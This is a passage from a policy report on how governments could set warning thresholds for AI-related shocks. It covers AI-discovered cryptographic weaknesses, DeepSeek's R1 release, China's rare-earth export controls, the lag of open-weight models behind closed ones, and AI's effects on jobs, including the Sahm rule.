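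It also did not name the affected algorithms. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects outsiders' guesses. The chief executive of Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company whose staff had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he trusted that P-256, a very common elliptic curve, was "broken". Cryptographers call a system broken if any attack beats its intended security, even if the attack is impractical to run.

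### The dispute over secrecy

One argument for restriction is that cryptographic algorithms take a long time to replace. Publishing a software flaw usually does limited harm once a patch exists, but a mathematical attack could be public for years before most users had replaced the affected algorithm. No one can withdraw a published attack, just as no developer can recall an open-weight model. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials also fear China could steal the labs' work. A thief could use an attack without being able to discover it, so even unpublished research creates a risk, which grows as the labs do more of it.

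According to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, the NSA is considering security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptography work, and limits on commercial users' ability to look for weaknesses with AI. The agency would also see significant findings first.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts part of this case. She supports coordination between labs, security agencies and cryptographers, and careful disclosure of anything that threatens deployed systems, but she objects to slowing the research (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She argues that people trust cryptography because it has survived attempts to break it, so fewer attempts would leave users less sure of the systems they rely on. She also argues that no one can assume mathematical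 discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in the field, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

Events support her view on containment. Anthropic and OpenAI independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis within weeks of each other, and each separately found weaknesses in deployed cryptography. A third company could probably do the same. CyberScoop estimates that open models trail unreleased ones by six to eight months. Even if the gap were twice that, secrecy would protect a finding for perhaps 16 months, about a third of the time left until the end of 2030, the year of the US federal deadline for replacing vulnerable cryptography.

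Sixteen months would still be valuable, which is a good reason to withhold methods. It is a weaker reason for a long pause, because that would also stop the companies from learning which systems to replace first. A short pause while they secure their files is easier to defend. Soghoian thinks telling labs to stop is unwise and would not work. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that industry and independent experts expect such controls to harm national security.

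Soghoian also criticises how much the government has withheld. Without knowing which algorithms are affected, organisations may rush into upgrades that cost more and cause outages. Defenders need to know which algorithm is weak and the deadline for replacing it, but not how the attack works. Naming the algorithm would help rivals somewhat, though the NSA's guidance has already let outsiders make plausible guesses. Soghoian wants NIST to speak for the government, and wants independent cryptographers to be briefed and allowed to discuss what they are told. The NSA both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, so outsiders can't easily tell which purpose its secrecy serves.

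### A response time measured in years

The official timetables give a rough measure of how long replacement takes:

| Systems | Deadline for post-quantum cryptography | Time from the NSA's call on 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New purchases for US national security systems | 1 January 2027 | 30 days |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | First half of 2027 | Up to 7 months |
| Google's own systems | 2029 | 2 to 3 years |
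| US federal agencies | 2030 | 3 to 4 years |
| British organisations generally | 2035 | 8 to 9 years |

The deadlines for the American government and Google come from *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). The British deadline comes from the National Cyber Security Centre's 2025 timetable, which asked for the most important systems to move by 2031. The Centre's chief executive now wants organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to go faster, but still recommends a measured approach for most users. The European Union's 2025 roadmap set a deadline of the end of 2030 for high-risk systems. NIST (2026) has called for an aggressive acceleration and, as Soghoian notes, plans to retire the old standards earlier than scheduled.

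Some organisations will miss these targets. The AI companies can move in months because they control most of their own software. A hospital or power grid operator may have equipment that nobody can update, and must find that equipment before planning how to replace it.

In June, before Anthropic published the HAWK result, President Trump signed an executive order on post-quantum cryptography that moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. The United States was therefore already responding when the AI findings arrived, although it had designed that response mainly for quantum computers. Under Haasnoot and colleagues' rule for the latest moment to decide, the order would still have come too late if a practical attack appeared before 2030.

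Most of the powers the government used were weak. It can set binding rules for its own systems, but the NSA and NIST can only advise most private companies. The reported pause appears to have been a request rather than an order. VandeHei compares the NSA's wider, largely hidden scrutiny of unreleased models to a secret regulatory regime.

### Why this was hard to list

The code-breaking skill came with general mathematical ability and didn't require a specialised model, so an agency that tracked only hacking tests such as The Last Ones could have missed it. Anthropic says that in one year language models went from failing against the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed in years of review. Public warnings came after the July result. Pimpale (2026) argued in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, on 9 September, that AI mathematics might break public-key encryption,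 which includes RSA and elliptic-curve encryption. By then the companies and the government had been discussing the subject in private for weeks or months.

A broken candidate alone would be a poor warning sign, because standards competitions exist to find weak candidates. Researchers had broken SIKE, an earlier post-quantum candidate, in an hour on a laptop. HAWK was more informative because a non-specialist using a general-purpose model had found, for $100,000, a weakness that years of expert review had missed. A watch list could have used such a result as its first threshold and tracked progress with CryptanalysisBench, a test built by Anthropic and three universities. Meeting that threshold could have triggered an inventory of vulnerable systems and a confidential check on what the labs' unreleased models could do. The NSA made its public call 127 days after the HAWK announcement, and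 Anthropic had given the government an advance copy.

A public benchmark cannot measure a model that its developer hasn't released, so a second threshold would have to rely on private reports from developers. Anthropic and OpenAI reported voluntarily, but a standing duty to report any weakness in deployed cryptography would also cover companies less willing to do so. A panel from NIST, the NSA and universities could check each report. If the panel confirmed a weakness, the algorithm's name and a date for replacing it would be published, but the method would stay secret.

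The list would need separate entries for the old algorithms and the new ones. For RSA and elliptic curves, it matters little whether the threat is a quantum computer or an AI-found theorem, because the replacement is the same. A serious attack on lattices would undermine that replacement. NIST has approved or selected some backups that use other mathematics, but they help only organisations that can change algorithms without rebuilding their systems. Otto calls this ability crypto-agility, and the NSA's advisory treats it as no less important than the strength of any single algorithm.

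## DeepSeek and other unexpected moves by states and foreign companies

Anthropic and OpenAI told the American government about their cryptographic findings months before the public heard of them. Governments cannot count on the same notice from a foreign company. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming, and let anyone download it for free. A week later Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, lost more market value in a day than any company before it.

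### What DeepSeek released

R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes how to make one. The researchers started with V3, a general model the company had released in December 2024, and gave it problems with checkable answers but, at this stage, no worked solutions to imitate. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem, and a program scored them for correctness and format. Training then made the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored above the average of the 16. The model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

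DeepSeek also trained the finished R1 on selected written examples, partly to make its reasoning readable. It scored 79.8% on AIME, against 79.2% for o1. It was well behind o1 on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, with 30.1% against 47.0%.

DeepSeek published R1's weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, and also released several smaller models trained on R1's output. By the time *Nature* published the R1 paper that September, users had downloaded the model 10.9 million times, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Competitors could also copy the method from the paper.

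### What the training cost included

Much of the alarm was about cost, and the figure that circulated was for training V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) counts 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips and assumes a rental price of $2 an hour, which comes to $5.576 million. This total covers V3's official training but not earlier research and trial runs. Because it is based on the rental price of computing, it also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips.

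DeepSeek did not disclose R1's training cost until September. Training R1 on top of V3 took 147,000 chip hours, or $294,000 at $2 per hour, bringing the combined training cost of the two models to about $5.9 million. Estimates for the whole V3 project range from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

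DeepSeek's efficiency was real, since Scientific American puts the cost of rival models at tens of millions of dollars. But Channels TV's *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600bn In Value As Chinese AI Firm Jolts Shares* (2025) described the chatbot as matching American leaders for a fraction of their investments. That claim compares the cost of DeepSeek's final training runs with its rivals' spending on research, staff and data centres.

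### The market fall and the official reactions

On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. Channels TV put the loss at $589 billion, while Daily Sabah's *Global selloff sheds $600B off Nvidia's value as DeepSeek jolts AI sector* (2025) put it at $593 billion. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell more than 3%, but the Dow Jones rose. By Tuesday, Nvidia was up nearly 6% in Frankfurt.

President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" on the day of the fall. On 30 January Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. Australia banned the company's products from government devices on 4 February, and the same week a Republican and a Democrat in the US Congress proposed a similar ban. On 15 February DeepSeek withdrew its app from South Korean app stores at the privacy regulator's request.

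These measures dealt with an app that sent personal data to China, but not with the model's weights, which anyone could run on their own computers without sending DeepSeek anything. Regulators acted quickly because they already had the necessary powers.

The US government took longer to respond on chips. On 9 April, 79 days after the release, the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20, the chip that had replaced the H800 in the Chinese market. Citing DeepSeek, members of Congress had been pressing for such a restriction since January. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences.

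### What was public beforehand

DeepSeek's progress had been publicly visible for a year. In January 2024 it published a paper on its version of the mixture-of-experts design, which divides a model into specialised parts and uses only a few of them at a time. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces the design back to Google's work in 2020 and concludes that V3's architecture was unsurprising, though it adds "with 20/20 hindsight!" DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024 (Lambert, *Open Language Models*, 2026) and put a preview of R1 on its website that November. In its V3 report in December, DeepSeek claimed that the model performed comparably to leading closed models, gave the $5.576 million figure and explained that V3 had learned some of its reasoning from "one of the DeepSeek R1 series models".

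The cost figure had been public for a month when Nvidia's shares fell, and R1 had been public for a week. Governments had overlooked the figure, but so had investors with a great deal of money at stake.

Each sign was easy to discount. Companies often exaggerate how good their models are. The V3 report appeared between Christmas and New Year, and R1 came out on the day of Trump's inauguration, when much of the government was being replaced. American policy also relied on chip controls, in force since October 2022, to hold Chinese developers back. An official who trusted those controls could assume that V3's low cost was exaggerated or that DeepSeek had used smuggled chips. American officials suspected DeepSeek of holding restricted chips, though Nvidia later confirmed it had delivered the H800s before the restrictions on them took effect.

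British planners had listed ownership of and access to AI models as an uncertainty in scenarios developed in 2023. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which updates those scenarios, found that the original list of uncertainties still held up. It says that DeepSeek's release and China's later lead in open-weight models ended "America's uncontested AI leadership". But listing an uncertainty in a scenario document doesn't set a threshold for action or make anyone responsible for monitoring it, and nobody had the job of reading the V3 report in December and deciding whether it mattered.

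### China's rare-earth controls

A state can change its policy with far fewer advance signs. On 9 October 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce announced its broadest export controls yet on rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in high-performance magnets and many other products. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply. The new controls covered five more elements and some processing equipment, and for the first time they applied to goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The United States has long used the same kind of rule for chips. The ministry also said it would decide case by case on exports intended for making advanced chips or for developing AI with potential military uses.

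China had used export controls before. In 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use, and since April 2025 it had required licences to export seven rare earths. Governments could foresee that China might use such controls again, but not when. The best clue to the timing was the US Commerce Department's decision on 29 September to extend its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. China's announcement came ten days later.

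Presidents Trump and Xi reached a deal in South Korea on 30 October, 21 days after the announcement. The controls on the five elements were not due to start until 8 November, and most of the rules on foreign-made goods not until 1 December. China suspended the October measures for a year, and the United States suspended its new ownership rule. No one could have built a refinery in three weeks, so negotiation was the only response fast enough.

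The dispute is unsettled. On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension was due to end, China extended it to 10 January 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the extension preserves part of the deal between the presidents. *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) links its timing to another meeting they were expected to hold. The April 2025 licences remain in force. *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the 2024 ban on gallium and the other metals is also suspended, until 27 January, but that China still forbids exports of dual-use goods to American military users.

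### How far behind open-weight models are

Governments can use public data to track the gap between open-weight and closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

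The gap in hacking is wider. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found in October that the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 160 on Epoch AI's hacking index, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Mythos Preview scored 165. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

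Other estimates come from Epoch AI's general index, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks.

| Source | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
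| AISI | Hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Raschka's and Barry's figures differ partly because they measure different skills, and a model can be close to the frontier in general but further behind in hacking. They also compare different models, because Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 4 November, after Barry's analysis. The gap also looks about twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, possibly because developers can train for public benchmarks, deliberately or by accident.

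Even for a single model, the estimated lag depends on the measure used. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind at its release. On AIME, however, R1 matched a version of o1 dated 17 December 2024, so on competition mathematics alone DeepSeek was about five weeks behind.

The measured gap also depends heavily on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind 29 days later, although the model had not changed. If an open-weight leader starts L days behind and the next one arrives T days later, the gap grows to L + T before the next release and averages L + T/2. With a starting gap of 64 days and releases 120 days apart, it would range from 64 to 184 days and average 124. An agency should compare gaps at release, because a threshold on the daily figure would trigger alarms that reflected only the timing of releases.

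The gap is most useful for estimating how much warning governments will have. AISI's figures suggest that anyone will be able to download a similar model four to seven months after a closed model shows a dangerous skill. To be ready by then, work on a defence that takes nine months to build would have to start two to five months before the closed model appears. Raschka notes that companies may reach a given score privately before they release anything, so a government that can test unreleased models gets some extra warning.

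A relative gap can also hide how capable the open models have become. In a controlled test described by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3 used fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. The best closed models were well ahead of GLM-5.3 on the hacking index, but their lead does not protect people with unpatched browsers from such attacks.

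### Gaps between countries

The gap between open and closed models is easy to confuse with the gap between China and the United States. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model, was 71 days behind at its release in July 2024, a smaller gap than R1's. An alarm based only on the open-weight gap would have been triggered by Llama but might have missed R1, which surprised people because a Chinese company had made it, and cheaply. A watch list therefore needs a separate figure for how far behind the best Chinese model is, whether open or closed. On Raschka's index, that gap was at most 93 days in December 2026, and it would be smaller if a closed Chinese model scored higher than Kimi.

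Chips are a slower indicator. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that new chips are easier to track than those already sold, because very few factories make them, whereas smuggled chips leave few formal records. Most computing power is in fairly few large data centres, which are slow to build and hard to hide.

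These totals would not have revealed R1 in advance. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, while Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000. He also cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the upper end, a country's stock of chips would soon be a poor guide to what its companies could build. Chip counts are better evidence of how many large models a country can train and how many users it can serve.

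### Surprises that leave traces and decisions that don't

Technical evidence of a new capability usually appears early, because researchers publish papers and companies release earlier versions that outsiders can test. But only a few officials may know of a political decision before they announce it. The American restrictions of June 2026 surprised allies in this way.

Decisions are also easier to undo. Barnett, who works at an institute that wants governments to be able to halt AI development, lists 15 developments that could prevent a halt and assesses how reversible each one is. He considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, but a state's refusal to allow inspections reversible. The rare-earth controls and the H20 restriction fit this pattern, since governments suspended or relaxed both within about three months. But the effects can outlast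 the decision, because a manufacturer that has lost a supplier may pay for years to avoid depending on it again.

Official texts help a little in predicting political moves. Export notices, or a statute such as China's emergency law, show what a government can do, and sometimes when a measure begins or ends. Since they rarely show what it will do next, preparation has to focus on the damage a move would cause. A reserve of supplies should last for the time needed to respond, minus the warning time. If controls start 53 days after their announcement, as most of the rules on foreign-made goods would have done, a manufacturer that needs a year to switch suppliers needs about ten months of stock. The same calculation applies to an export ban or a war over Taiwan.

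A watch-list entry for DeepSeek could have set this threshold: a foreign developer reports results close to the best closed models at a small fraction of the usual computing cost. V3 met it in late December 2024, over three weeks before R1 and a month before the market fall. Because such reports are often exaggerated, the initial response should have been inexpensive. A government laboratory would have tested the model within two weeks, and the officials responsible for chip controls would have reviewed whether their assumptions still held. That would not have stopped R1, but ministers would have known what the $5.576 million figure left out before the markets reacted to it.

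An entry for export controls would look more like a calendar, listing when existing measures expire and when the government's own trade restrictions are due, since those restrictions may provoke retaliation. The entry's owner would check reserves before each date. For the American government, the next two expiry dates are 10 and 27 January 2027.

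## Job loss and the search for a measurable trigger

Unlike export controls, large job losses from AI would probably come without an official notice, and economists still disagree about whether they have begun. By late 2026 the United States had not seen mass job loss from AI, but employers were hiring fewer young people into the occupations most exposed to it.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

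The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at American firms. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models, then compares employment by age since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. It first appeared in August 2025, and the latest version covers data to June 2026.

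Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (1 − 0.89/1.10). Older workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

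The study's successive headline figures of 13%, 16% and 19% are not comparable, because the first two came from a regression that adjusted for shocks to particular firms and the third comes from a simpler measure. On the simpler measure, the shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% 11 months later.

The declines came mainly from firms hiring less. Young workers in exposed jobs did not lose or leave them more often than before, and base pay hardly changed. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task outright, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it as an aid.

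Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the decline. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation narrows the gap between the most and least exposed groups from 18 points to 9. The smaller gap is hard to interpret because AI may be replacing the knowledge that universities teach. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic and were already falling back before ChatGPT. Their relative position has dropped about 30 points from its 2020 peak, and roughly 13 of those points reversed the boom.

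The size of the effect outside ADP's customers is also uncertain. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's much broader American Community Survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. But in professional, information and financial services, the gaps in the two sources are very close, and both exceed 20 points.

### Little sign in the totals

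Studies of the whole workforce find much smaller effects. Yale University's Budget Lab measured how workers were distributed across occupations in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes a broadly stable labour market, whereas automation at scale should have shrunk the share of workers in the most vulnerable occupations. Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025) reports that the occupational mix looked much as it had when personal computers and the internet arrived.

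SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from a Stanford research institute, reports that since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. In Census Bureau data, only 5% of firms report that AI has affected their employment, and as many report gains as losses. Recent graduates are doing worse. Their unemployment rate reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years.

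These results are compatible with the payroll study. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of its sample, so a large change in that group can leave the total almost unchanged.

Official figures show that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, yet unemployment was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier. It fell partly because a smaller share of people were working or looking for work. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which republishes the government's data, shows this participation rate falling from 62.5% to 61.8% over the year. If the rate had stayed at 62.5% and all the extra people had been looking for work without finding it, unemployment would have been 5.1%. That is an upper limit, since many who left the workforce will have retired or gone to study.

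Output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). That growth is at the low end of its range over the past two years and gives no sign of machines replacing workers on a large scale. Labour's share of income looks more worrying. Pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), and 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. High profits for any reason would also reduce labour's share, so the figure is not specific evidence of AI's effect.

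### Why the cause is hard to establish

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates sharply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. SIEPR cites two papers that find hiring in occupations exposed to AI started to fall between those dates, when AI could hardly have been responsible. It considers AI a more plausible cause from 2024, when models were better and more firms were using them.

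Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that occupations sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend not to be exposed to AI, and that adjusting for this sensitivity barely changes their result. They concede that their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. Their better argument is that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

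Technology companies also hired too many people during the pandemic, but that can't fully explain the gap, which remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations. Remote work is harder to rule out as a cause. It makes training beginners more difficult, and another team, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that it explains much of the apparent effect of AI.

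Employers' explanations for job cuts are unreliable. A company that cuts staff to pay for data centres, or because it overhired, may prefer to attribute the cuts to AI. Axios reported that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 17,375 American job cuts explicitly linked to AI in the first nine months of 2025. Such a count can overstate AI's effect on jobs because some firms use AI as an excuse, or understate it because the count leaves out people whom firms never hired.

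Official job statistics arrive quickly, but they can change later and sometimes have gaps. In its November report, the government cut its estimate of jobs added in September 2026 from 60,000 to 3,000. Revisions can also change the figures for a whole year. *A Year With No Jobs* predicted that revised data would show net job growth close to zero in 2025. The government never collected the household survey for October 2025 because of a lapse in funding.

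The monthly household survey is also too small to follow young workers in particular occupations reliably. Most research tracks occupations or industries rather than tasks, as Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* points out. The data therefore wouldn't show, for example, that a paralegal now spends half the day checking AI drafts.

### Alarmed, patient or excited

*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, divides expert opinion into three camps. The alarmed expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar work over roughly the next decade. The patient expect change over several decades, because AI is unreliable, learns poorly on the job and requires firms to reorganise. The excited expect AI to create more work than it destroys, as cheaper services raise demand and new businesses appear.

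Two disagreements separate them. The alarmed and the patient differ over how fast AI will improve and how fast firms will adopt it. The alarmed and the excited can agree that both will happen quickly and still differ over whether new jobs will make up for the old ones. Tawil therefore recommends tracking AI's performance on real work, its adoption by firms, and signs of whether it replaces workers or assists them. The three positions imply roughly these readings:

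| Indicator | Alarmed | Patient | Excited | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects AI completes to a professional standard | Rises fast | Rises slowly | Either | 4% in March 2026, 41% in November |
| Firms using AI | Most within years | Deep use takes decades | Either | About 20%, usually for a few functions |
| Employment in the most exposed jobs | Falls at all ages | Changes slowly | Grows | Up 4% since 2022, but down among the young |
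| Pay in exposed jobs | Falls | Changes slowly | Rises | No clear difference in base pay |

The freelance figures come from the Remote Labor Index, a test made of real paid projects. Tawil cited the March score of 4.17% as evidence for the patient camp. Eight months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The patient camp's argument about capability is now much weaker, but its argument about adoption has held up better, since unemployment fell over the same months.

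### How the Sahm rule works

Tawil calls for thresholds that would trigger stronger intervention but doesn't set any. The best-known model for such a threshold is a recession indicator that the American economist Claudia Sahm proposed as a way to start stimulus payments automatically. *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* takes the average unemployment rate of the latest three months and subtracts the lowest three-month average of the previous 12 months. A result of 0.5 percentage points or more signals the start of a recession.

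Unemployment was 4.2% in September 2026, 4.1% in October and 4.0% in November, an average of 4.10%. The lowest three-month average in the year before was 4.13%, so the indicator was −0.03, far below the threshold.

Averaging over three months filters out noise but delays the signal. If unemployment jumped to 5% in December 2026 and stayed there, the indicator would reach only 0.27 that month and would cross the threshold in January, at 0.57. The government would publish the January figure on 5 February 2027.

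The Sahm rule last signalled a recession in the summer of 2024, when its indicator rose from 0.43 in June to 0.53 in July, but no recession followed. Sahm said on the day of the signal that she did not think one had begun (Daniel 2024, *This recession indicator is flashing red*). DataSetIQ's *The Sahm Rule Explained* attributes the rise partly to immigration, which had added people to the labour force faster than they found work. *A Year With No Jobs* notes, however, that hiring did weaken that summer. The indicator came close to giving another signal in November 2025, when it reached 0.43 before declining.

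### Losses the rule would miss

Estimates based on the payroll study indicate that job losses confined to young workers would not have triggered the rule. Workers aged 22 to 25 were under 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them held jobs in the two most exposed groups, so those jobs were at most 5.7% of the total. Employment in them is 21 points lower than if it had kept pace, a shortfall of about 1.2% of all jobs. Even if each missing job had put one person out of work, unemployment would have risen by about 1.2 points over 43 months, or about 0.33 points a year.

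In practice the effect on the unemployment rate would be smaller still, because some young people return to study or stop looking for work and so aren't counted as unemployed. In Quartz, the economist Aaron Terrazas makes a similar argument about white-collar workers. He thinks hiring rates and job postings are now more informative than the headline unemployment rate, because weakness in the job market increasingly shows up as underemployment and people leaving the workforce.

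The rule also misses slow losses at any age. If unemployment rose by 0.03 points every month, the indicator would settle at 0.36 and never trigger, although unemployment would be 1.8 points higher after five years. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) includes a scenario in which unemployment gradually rises by 2 points while labor force participation falls by 4, so the unemployment rate would miss two-thirds of the damage.

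Applying the rule to a vulnerable group would help, but small groups need a different threshold. The unemployment rate among recent graduates rose by an average of 0.53 percentage points a year in the three years to early 2026, so a trigger set at 0.5 would have switched on and off with ordinary fluctuations.

### Can support wait for the evidence?

Sarma and colleagues argued that labour-market policy, unlike security policy, can follow observed effects. There is a good case for this, since nobody yet knows which workers will need help. *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, published in The Argument, describes a hypothetical government that subsidises early-career workers and then finds that mid-career workers were the ones in trouble. Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, sees little evidence that AI job losses call for specially designed policies. Dynan and colleagues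 note that slow change also does less harm, because some workers retire and newcomers choose other fields.

The argument fails if support takes longer to set up than the job losses take to arrive. Anthropic (2026) points out in its *Economic Policy Framework* that many states still run unemployment insurance on old computer systems. The volume of claims overwhelmed these systems during the pandemic, and states took months to carry out emergency benefit extensions. A federal programme from 1970 is meant to extend benefits automatically when a state's unemployment is high, but its triggers can fire late and unevenly, so Congress has repeatedly had to pass extensions itself.

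Job losses from automation may also happen suddenly. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research that up to 90% of them happen in the first year of a recession. If so, a government could learn little from several calm years about how many claims it might soon have to pay. Sahm is more worried about gradual losses. In Asia Business Daily's *'Sahm's Rule' Creator Skeptical of Citrini Report*, she expects governments to hesitate over these but respond strongly to sudden ones.

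Sarma and colleagues are therefore right that payments can wait for evidence that people need them, but wrong that the systems for delivering them can wait too. A modern claims system would be useful in any recession, and it doesn't require anyone to prove that AI caused a particular layoff. The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* warns against requiring such proof, citing Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct federal programme whose restrictive rules kept workers from getting benefits.

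General unemployment insurance has a large gap, however, because it pays people who have lost a job, while the clearest evidence so far of AI's effect on employment concerns young people who were never hired. Anthropic proposes monthly payments for new entrants to the job market who have searched for work without success, but only once unemployment reaches about 10%.

### Proposals for data and support

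Anthropic's plan uses the unemployment rate as its main trigger. At around 5%, it recommends preparation, including wage insurance and training grants. At around 10%, the company would support extending unemployment benefits, as well as regulation to slow displacement, provided the rules covered every firm. If unemployment rose above historical peaks, it would consider new taxes and a universal basic income. The company also wants governments to watch participation, wages and labour's share of income, but it sets no thresholds for them. A government that followed only the unemployment rate could therefore miss the losses seen so far. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* also calls for automatic support through cash, training and wage insurance.

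Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker accepts a lower salary. If it covered half the gap, someone who went from $60,000 to $45,000 would receive $7,500 a year for a limited time. American evidence suggests it gets people back to work and largely pays for itself through lower benefit payments and higher tax revenue. Anthropic acknowledges that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Tawil would start with pilots in occupations likely to shrink, such as customer service.

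Collecting better data would be cheaper and help under all three of Tawil's positions. In its main survey, the Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI, but not how much or for what. Tawil suggests that the Labor Department get more detailed figures from AI developers and payroll companies. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the department to set up a research hub on AI and work. Anthropic would go further by requiring reports from AI companies and creating a small government unit to flag the signals that should trigger a response.

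In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would make large employers report job cuts due to AI to the Labor Department. The reports would depend on employers' own accounts of why they cut jobs, and would need to count vacancies left unfilled as well as layoffs. If the bill has not passed by the time the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then be in control, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects them to expand education and training, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026).

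Governments may have limited time to do this calmly. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* guesses that a serious backlash will come if unemployment rises by two percentage points and the public blames AI, and that governments without good plans will then adopt bad ones.

### A two-step entry for jobs

Nearly three years after ChatGPT's launch, university researchers using private payroll data found the decline in employment among young workers. Company executives had predicted far larger losses. Neither the predictions nor the finding triggered an automatic response, because no agency had set one up. A watch list could use the payroll measure, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks publicly.

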